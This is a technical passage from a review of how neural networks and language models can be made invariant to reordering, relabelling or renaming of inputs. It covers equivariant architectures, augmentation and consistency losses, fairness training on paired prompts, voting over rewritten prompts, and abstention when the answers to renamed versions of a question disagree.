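The digits in a Sudoku are only labels, so swapping every 1 with every 4 in the puzzle makes the same swap in the solution. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) builds this symmetry into a small network that improves its answer over many passes. Earlier networks of this type give each digit its own embedding. The new one uses the same embedding for all digits and keeps a separate vector for every combination of cell and digit. One attention step passes information between cells and the next passes it between digits, so swapping two digits only swaps their vectors.

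The researchers trained the network on altered copies of 1,000 standard 9×9 puzzles and compared it with two earlier networks, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The first two rows show the share of puzzles solved completely, and the next two show the share of empty cells filled in correctly.

| | New network | TRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, solved | 93.7% | 71.9% | 63.5% |
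| 4×4, solved | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 16×16, correct cells | 52.0% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| 25×25, correct cells | 31.5% | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Number of weights | 2 million | 7 million | 27 million |

The older networks have no embeddings for the extra symbols in larger puzzles. The new network can process these symbols and does much better than guessing, but it solved none of the 16×16 or 25×25 puzzles. Being able to process new symbols therefore doesn't mean it has learned a method that works at every size.

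The comparison on 9×9 puzzles also somewhat favors the newer network. Freinschlag and colleagues note that none of the networks were trained extensively on puzzles with swapped digits, and such training might have helped the older ones. Another version of TRM that works only on grids of a fixed size has a reported score of 87.4%.

On ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, the new network did about as well as TRM. It scored 45.3% on the first version and 7.1% on the second, while TRM scored 44.6% and 7.8%. The new network's main benefit was that it needed only eight altered copies of each puzzle for training, while the older networks needed about 1,000. The scores are good for such small networks, but the researchers acknowledge that elaborate systems built around large language models achieved the strongest results on the second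 version.

Colours are not always interchangeable in these puzzles. If the rule is to turn red squares blue, for example, swapping red and green in the input changes what the solver should do. The researchers therefore let the network learn separate information about each colour for each puzzle. The network treats all colours alike at the start of training but can learn to treat them differently, so equal treatment is no longer guaranteed.

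The maze version of the network doesn't use the symmetry at all, because a wall can't change places with the starting point. It still solved 88.8% of mazes, compared with 85.3% for TRM. Something other than equivariance must explain that difference, and it may also have contributed to the Sudoku results.

### Marking what is interchangeable

In each of these designs, a person decides in advance what the network should ignore. Set-Based Prompting uses special markers for the start of a set, the start of each new item and the end of the set. Set-LLM needs its input already divided into sets and ordinary text. Işık and Li have to specify which tokens are variables, and Freinschlag and colleagues had to recognise that mazes are different from Sudoku.

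Identifying which parts of an input can be reordered or renamed is easy when a benchmark stores its options separately, or when every lower-case letter in a formula is a variable. It is much harder in ordinary text. A recipe may list its ingredients and steps in the same format, but only the ingredients can safely be reordered. Similarly, "Ana" can be replaced with another name in most word problems, but replacing "Paris" in a question about France can change the answer.

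Mistakes in the marking are serious because they force the network to ignore differences that matter. If someone marks the steps of a recipe as a set, the network must give the same answer whether the cook bakes the dough before or after shaping it. An ordinary model might get both cases right, but training can't teach this one to do so.

A language model could do the marking, but the guarantee would then depend on that model. If it recognised a set in one order and missed it in another, the final answers could differ again. The designs also cover only the invariance they were built for, and none covers paraphrase. Renaming a variable can still change Set-LLM's answer, and reordering the parts of a formula can still change the Symbol-Invariant Transformer's.

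## Can invariance be taught by training or imposed when the model is used?

Both approaches partly work. Training on rewritten examples makes a network less sensitive to the rewritings, but it doesn't guarantee invariance and can teach the network to ignore changes that matter. Asking a trained model several versions of a question and combining its answers makes the result more consistent, but can't correct an error the model makes on most versions. Neither approach requires a special network, whereas Set-LLM and similar designs do.

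### Augmentation and consistency losses

*Augmentation* adds rewritten copies of training examples, with the correct answer kept or adjusted. If the France question appears with Paris in every position, the rule "pick the first option" no longer fits the data. But the loss is still computed separately for each copy, without comparing the network's answers across copies.

A *consistency loss* makes this comparison. If f(x) is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the possible answers, the total loss is

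L = ℓ(f(x), y) + λ D(f(x), f(g·x)),

where y is the correct answer, ℓ is the usual training loss, D measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the answer should change with the rewriting, as letters do, the second list has to be translated back first. A common choice for D is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = Σ (p꜀ − q꜀) ln(p꜀/q꜀),

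summed over the possible answers c. Suppose a network gives Paris a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.6 in another, and gives the rest to Zurich. Then D = 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 4 = 0.54. If the probabilities were the same in both orders, D would be 0.

The penalty does not include the correct answer y. A network that always gives every city a probability of 1/4, or one that always answers Zurich, has D = 0 for every rewriting. Only the first term of the loss discourages these solutions. When the training data contains many different questions, that term keeps the network from giving the same answer to all of them. But a network can still lower the penalty by ignoring whatever the rewritings change, even when a similar change would alter the answer.

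A penalty also encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) contrasts it with a network of the form f₂(Σ f₁(zᵢ)), which processes each item separately and adds up the results, so the order of the items cannot affect the output. In an experiment by Karim and Chlon, penalising differences across an orbit helped less as the training set grew, and eventually did harm.

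### Shuffled premises and proof steps

Augmentation has improved logical reasoning in fairly small models. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, He, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. They trained each model on about 1,000 problems from each of three collections, one collection at a time, then repeated the training with one shuffled copy of each problem added. The table gives the average accuracy over the three collections.

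| Model | Original order, no copies | Original order, with copies | Shuffled order, no copies | Shuffled order, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.9% | 70.7% | 61.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.9% | 63.1% | 52.9% | 62.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.2% | 58.7% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

Adding the shuffled copies raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points, about equally on problems in their original order and on shuffled ones. The accuracy gap between the two was never more than about two points, and for Llama-3 it grew slightly, from 1.1 to 1.7. The models therefore learned the task better, but these averages are weak evidence that they became more invariant. Mistral also had a poor baseline. After ordinary fine-tuning, it scored about the same as guessing, with 53% on a collection with two possible answers and 25% on one with four.

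To check that the gain did not come only from longer training, He and colleagues compared models after the same number of training steps. The shuffled copies still helped, so the researchers attribute the gain to the augmentation. However, a model trained without the copies sees the same wording more often, so the copies may have helped partly by making the problems harder to memorise.

The researchers also shuffled the steps of written solutions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a solution to each problem and listed which earlier steps each step relied on. If the first two steps are independent of each other and the third uses both results, the first two can swap places but the third must stay last. Adding one valid reordering of a solution, where one existed, raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Shuffling the steps regardless of these dependencies usually worked less well. On shuffled problems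 from one collection, it left Llama-3's accuracy 7.6 points lower than valid reordering did.

More copies did not always help. On one collection, accuracy on problems in their original order was 77.3% with one shuffled copy of each problem, 83.5% with three and 77.7% with five. He and colleagues conclude that too much augmentation does harm, but the drop at five copies could be chance variation between training runs. In another of their experiments, Mistral's accuracy jumped by 18 points between similar degrees of shuffling, with no clear pattern.

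### Equal treatment in open-ended answers

Consistency is harder to define when a model writes free text, because two answers can use different words and be equally good. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. For example, advice on opening a bank account should not depend on gender, but advice on cancer screening may.

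They first fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, then used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a second network called a reward model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The standard method, GRPO, compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it does nothing to keep the answers to paired prompts alike. The reward model was also biased and tended to score identical answers higher when the prompt described a white person or a man.

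Demir and colleagues tried four ways of comparing the paired prompts. One is a consistency loss on the probabilities of the next token, which also penalises harmless differences such as "he" and "she". Another averages the reward that an answer gets under both prompts. A third adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for answers to the two prompts. But suppose the reward model adds two points to everything written in response to the man's prompt. Then μ and μ′ differ even if the answers are equally good. The fourth method therefore rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman and scores them under the woman's prompt, alongside the answers written for her. It also does the reverse. Any bonus that comes with the prompt now applies to both sets of answers and cancels out.

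Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but more biased. The resulting model had the largest gap between groups on a test of yes/no decisions and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. The four alternatives gained about as much helpfulness with less bias, and three language models that judged the open-ended answers gave the fourth the highest scores. Training with the loss on next-token probabilities worked well on tests with fixed choices but much worse in free text, where paired answers began alike and then diverged. A consistency test with fixed choices can therefore miss differences in what a model writes.

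None of the methods kept the model as consistent as it was before reinforcement learning. Demir and colleagues describe that earlier model as "invariant and unhelpful", which makes it a milder case of a model that always gives the same answer. The training also depended on labels marking which differences matter. In an experiment with all kinds of pairs, they applied their methods only to pairs whose answers should match, and answers to the other pairs did not get worse. The study tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

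### Training that removes too much

In Dong and Qin's spanning-tree study, networks that learned to ignore harmless single-edge attachments were also more likely to miss two-edge attachments that changed the answer. Dong and Qin also tested changing the answer without attaching anything, by lowering the weight of an edge outside the tree until the tree had to include it.

The table gives results for graphs of 16 nodes with 16 nodes attached. A response means that the network changed its prediction for an edge whose correct label had changed.

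| Method | Unwanted changes | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Augmentation | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Augmentation and penalty (λ = 10) | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only (λ = 10) | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Standard training, each block run separately | 0.00% | 98.1% | 99.5% |

The trained networks still detected nearly every weight change, but missed between a quarter and a third of the two-edge attachments. A researcher who tested only weight changes would have concluded that the training improved invariance without doing any harm. The share of correctly solved graphs on which the network both ignored the harmless attachment and handled the weight change correctly rose from 97.0% to 98.9%. A test for over-invariance needs to include changes that look like the ones the network learned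 to ignore.

Random variation can't explain the loss. On the same 1,000 two-edge attachments, there were 179 to 354 cases where the standard network responded and a network trained for invariance did not, and only 6 to 16 cases of the reverse. The penalty is not the only cause, because augmentation alone also produced the loss, even though it gave the network the correct label for every edge of the enlarged graph.

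The trade-off was worse for another type of network, which passes information only between neighbouring nodes. Augmentation and a strong penalty reduced its unwanted changes only from 8.30% to 7.26%, while its response to two-edge attachments fell from 82.5% to 64.4%.

The last row of the table shows that this trade-off isn't inherent to the task. A *block* is a part of the graph that stays connected if any one node is removed. Attaching nodes through one edge adds new blocks but leaves the old ones unchanged, so a network that processes each block separately gets the same input for the original edges. Processing blocks separately removed every unwanted change from the network with standard training and kept its responses. When Dong and Qin did the same with networks that had learned to ignore attachments, most of the lost response did not come back.

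To process blocks separately, someone has to know how to divide the task, which is rarely possible in ordinary language. A more general remedy might be to add training examples that have been changed in ways that alter the answer, paired with their new answers. The study tested no training method that did this.

### Stating the invariance in the prompt

Telling the model that the order of the options doesn't matter would be simpler, but prompting was not enough in a study of tasks with lists by Yoon and colleagues. Changes to the prompt and its format did not make the model's behaviour independent of order, so the researchers had to change how the model handled positions. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) includes this study in its review of 186 papers on whether language models can replace networks designed for particular kinds of data.

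Rezaee has high confidence that a prompt rarely restores exact invariance in the cases that researchers have measured, but the evidence is narrow. Yoon and colleagues compared accuracy in an average order with accuracy in the worst order, and this comparison doesn't show how often individual answers change. Rezaee also cites a proof that no prompt can make a small transformer with one attention layer do certain tasks, but the proof doesn't cover the much deeper models in use.

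Whether an explicit statement reduces violations at all is one of the review's open questions. Rezaee proposes to measure the largest change in the output over all reorderings π,

max |f(x) − f(π(x))|,

with and without the statement. There are reasons to expect either result. Instructions can change how a model behaves, but they often fail to override strong habits from training. An instruction also leaves the causal mask and the position encodings in place, so the model still has to find a way to ignore the order. A fair experiment would compare the statement with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since any added text might change some answers.

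### Averaging over rewritings

Test-time symmetrization leaves the model alone and changes how people use it. Let F(g·x) be the model's scores for the possible answers when it sees version g·x, such as the probability it gives to each city. The method takes the average over all |G| versions,

q(x) = (1/|G|) Σ F(g·x),

and chooses the answer with the highest average. Starting from another version only changes the order in which the scores are added, so the result is always the same. A vote works in the same way. The model described earlier that chose Paris in 14 of the 24 orders would be right 58% of the time in a random order, but a vote over all 24 always gives Paris.

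Many people already ask a model the same prompt several times and take a vote, which is known as *self-consistency*. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that this can't replace rewriting the prompt. Suppose two models always answer Zurich when the cities are in the printed order. In the other 23 orders, the first model answers Paris and the second still answers Zurich. A vote over all 24 orders gives Paris for the first and Zurich for the second, but repeating the printed version gives Zurich for both. If each model is equally likely to be in use, any method that relies only on the printed version will get the result of the full vote wrong at least half the time.

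Their experiments used the same number of runs for both methods. The columns below show the accuracy of a single answer, of a vote over 16 answers to one version, and of a vote over one answer to each of 16 rewritings, in that order.

| Task and model | Single answer | 16 answers, one version | 16 rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count edges, 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 81% | 92% |
| Count edges, 16 nodes, Phi-4-mini | 71% | 89% | 99% |
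| Count edges, 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-14B | 63% | 71% | 69% |
| Count a node's edges, 16 nodes, Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 85% | 94% |
| Count a node's edges, 24 nodes, Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 40% | 38% |
| Find the tallest of 11 people, Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 79% | 99% |

The two small losses in the last column could be chance. In a separate comparison on counting edges, voting over repeated answers to one version levelled off at 89% after 64 runs, while voting over 64 rewritings reached 99.5%. On ARC-Challenge science questions, where Qwen2.5-7B already scored 91.8% with the original order, voting over 16 orders gained only 2.6 points over voting on the original order alone.

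Rewriting was significantly better than repeated sampling in 24 of 98 combinations of model, graph task and graph size, and significantly worse in three. Most of the gains came where the model changed its answer on more than half of the graphs but was right at least 40% of the time. Elsewhere, the average gain was zero. Rewriting helps mainly when a model can solve some versions of a problem but not others.

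### The number of rewritings

The average over a whole orbit is impossible to compute for large orbits, so Tahmasebi and Weber ask how well a random sample approximates it. They measure the *relative error*, which is the typical distance between the sample's average and the full average, divided by the typical distance between a single version's scores and the full average. At 1, the sample is no better than a single version, and at 0 it matches the full average. If S is a set of rewritings drawn at random, with repeats allowed, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

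relative error ≤ (8/3) √(ln(|G|/δ) / |S|).

For the France question with δ = 0.05, ln(24/0.05) = ln 480 = 6.17. With 24 draws, the bound is (8/3) √(6.17/24) = 1.35. A relative error of 1.35 would be worse than using a single version, so the bound is no use here. It falls just below 1 at 44 draws. Running each of the 24 orders once is better because it gives the full average exactly, whereas 24 random draws would miss about nine of them.

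The formula is more useful for large orbits. For the 20! relabellings of a 20-node graph, ln(20!/0.05) = 45.3. To get the relative error down to 0.5, one needs

|S| ≥ (8/3)² × 45.3 / 0.5² ≈ 1,290 draws.

That is a lot of runs for one question, but a tiny fraction of the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ versions. Going from 24 versions to 20! makes the orbit about 10¹⁷ times larger but requires only about seven times as many draws.

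The experiments used far fewer draws. With 16 draws from 20! relabellings, the bound is 4.5, which is too loose to guarantee anything, but votes over 16 rewritings often produced large gains. The measured relative error was close to 1/√|S| for every graph size tested, or about 0.25 with 16 draws. At that rate, four draws are enough for an error of 0.5.

The difference arises because the theorem guarantees that a single set of rewritings will work for every model and every way of scoring its answers. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that, for some kinds of rewriting, this guarantee requires a number of draws that grows with ln |G|. Someone using one model on one task doesn't need it. For one fixed model and question, the typical error of a random sample is 1/√|S| whatever the size of the orbit, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the size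 of the country.

If two options are nearly tied, a small error in the scores can change the final answer. So with a sample of 16 rewritings, the chosen answer may still depend on the version the user started from, though less often than before.

### Consistent but wrong

Averaging a model's answers over several versions of a question removes the differences between the answers and keeps whatever they have in common. Suppose a model gets a yes/no question right in 60% of the versions. A majority vote over 15 independently chosen versions would be right 79% of the time. If the model got only 40% of the versions right, the vote would be right 21% of the time.

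In the closed-loop task described earlier, a single answer wrongly reported a loop in 48% of cases on eight-node graphs without one, and the vote over rewritings did so in 62%. Repeated sampling from one version had a similar effect. More rewritings can't help in such cases because they only bring the result closer to an average that is wrong.

Symmetrization can also make up for missing augmentation. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small transformer to count edges, using graphs written in one standard format. It made no errors in that format but scored 85% on random rewritings, and a vote over 16 rewritings raised this to 99.5%. The same network trained on random rewritings was already invariant, so voting did not improve its accuracy. Augmentation requires more computation during training, while symmetrization multiplies the computation needed for every question.

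Voting over paraphrases also helps, but less than voting over exact rewritings. When a language model other than the one answering the questions reworded descriptions of 12-node graphs, voting over the rewordings that preserved the graph improved edge-counting accuracy by 9.8 points. At 24 nodes, accuracy reached 87%, compared with 100% for exact relabelling and reordering. Rewordings by the answering model itself were nearly identical to each other and gave no gain.

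### Abstaining when answers disagree

If a model gives different answers to versions of a question that should have the same answer, it may be better to give no answer than to take a vote. *Twin Worlds* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that a model should answer only from supplied passages. The method replaces names in the question and passages with invented ones of the same type, such as "Elian Voss" for a person, then restores the original names in the new answer. Changing the names is valid here because the answer has to come from the passages, not from what the model remembers about the names.

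They make k = 3 such versions, π₁ to π₃, and calculate

s = (1/k) Σ 1[πᵢ⁻¹(yᵢ) = y],

where y is the original answer, yᵢ is the answer in version i, πᵢ⁻¹ translates it back, and the bracket counts 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. The model answers if s is at least 0.60, so two of the three versions have to agree with the original.

In one example, the question is which position the footballer Gareth Bale played in his final season. The passage mentions only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" all five times on the original text, so asking the same question again could not have revealed that the passage doesn't give the answer. With invented names, the model answered "winger" once and replied twice that there was no information, so s = 0.33 and the model abstains.

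On a test whose passages never contain the answer, GPT-5.1 abstained on 5% of questions when asked directly and 70% with this method. On HotpotQA, where most questions can be answered, it abstained on only 0.3%. Nguyen and colleagues also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which repeated answers agreed and a separate check rated the passages as sufficient. Their method abstained on 71% of these, self-consistency on 9% and the sufficiency check on 11%. The comparison is unfair to self-consistency and the sufficiency check, because the researchers chose questions on which those methods fail. Four other methods, which were not used to select the questions, abstained on 18% to 31%.

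Whether a changed answer signals missing support depends on how the names are rewritten. With invented names, GPT-5.1's answers matched the original 80% of the time when the passages supported the answer and 22% when they did not. With paraphrased names, the figures were 81% and 80%, so disagreement gave almost no sign of an unsupported answer. A paraphrased name can still cue facts about the person that the model learned in training.

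Abstaining has drawbacks too. The method needs three extra runs per question, depends on software that finds the names, and doesn't suit mathematics or other tasks with few names. It can also reject correct answers, since even well-supported answers failed to match about a fifth of the time. Like voting, it can't catch an error that the model makes in every version.
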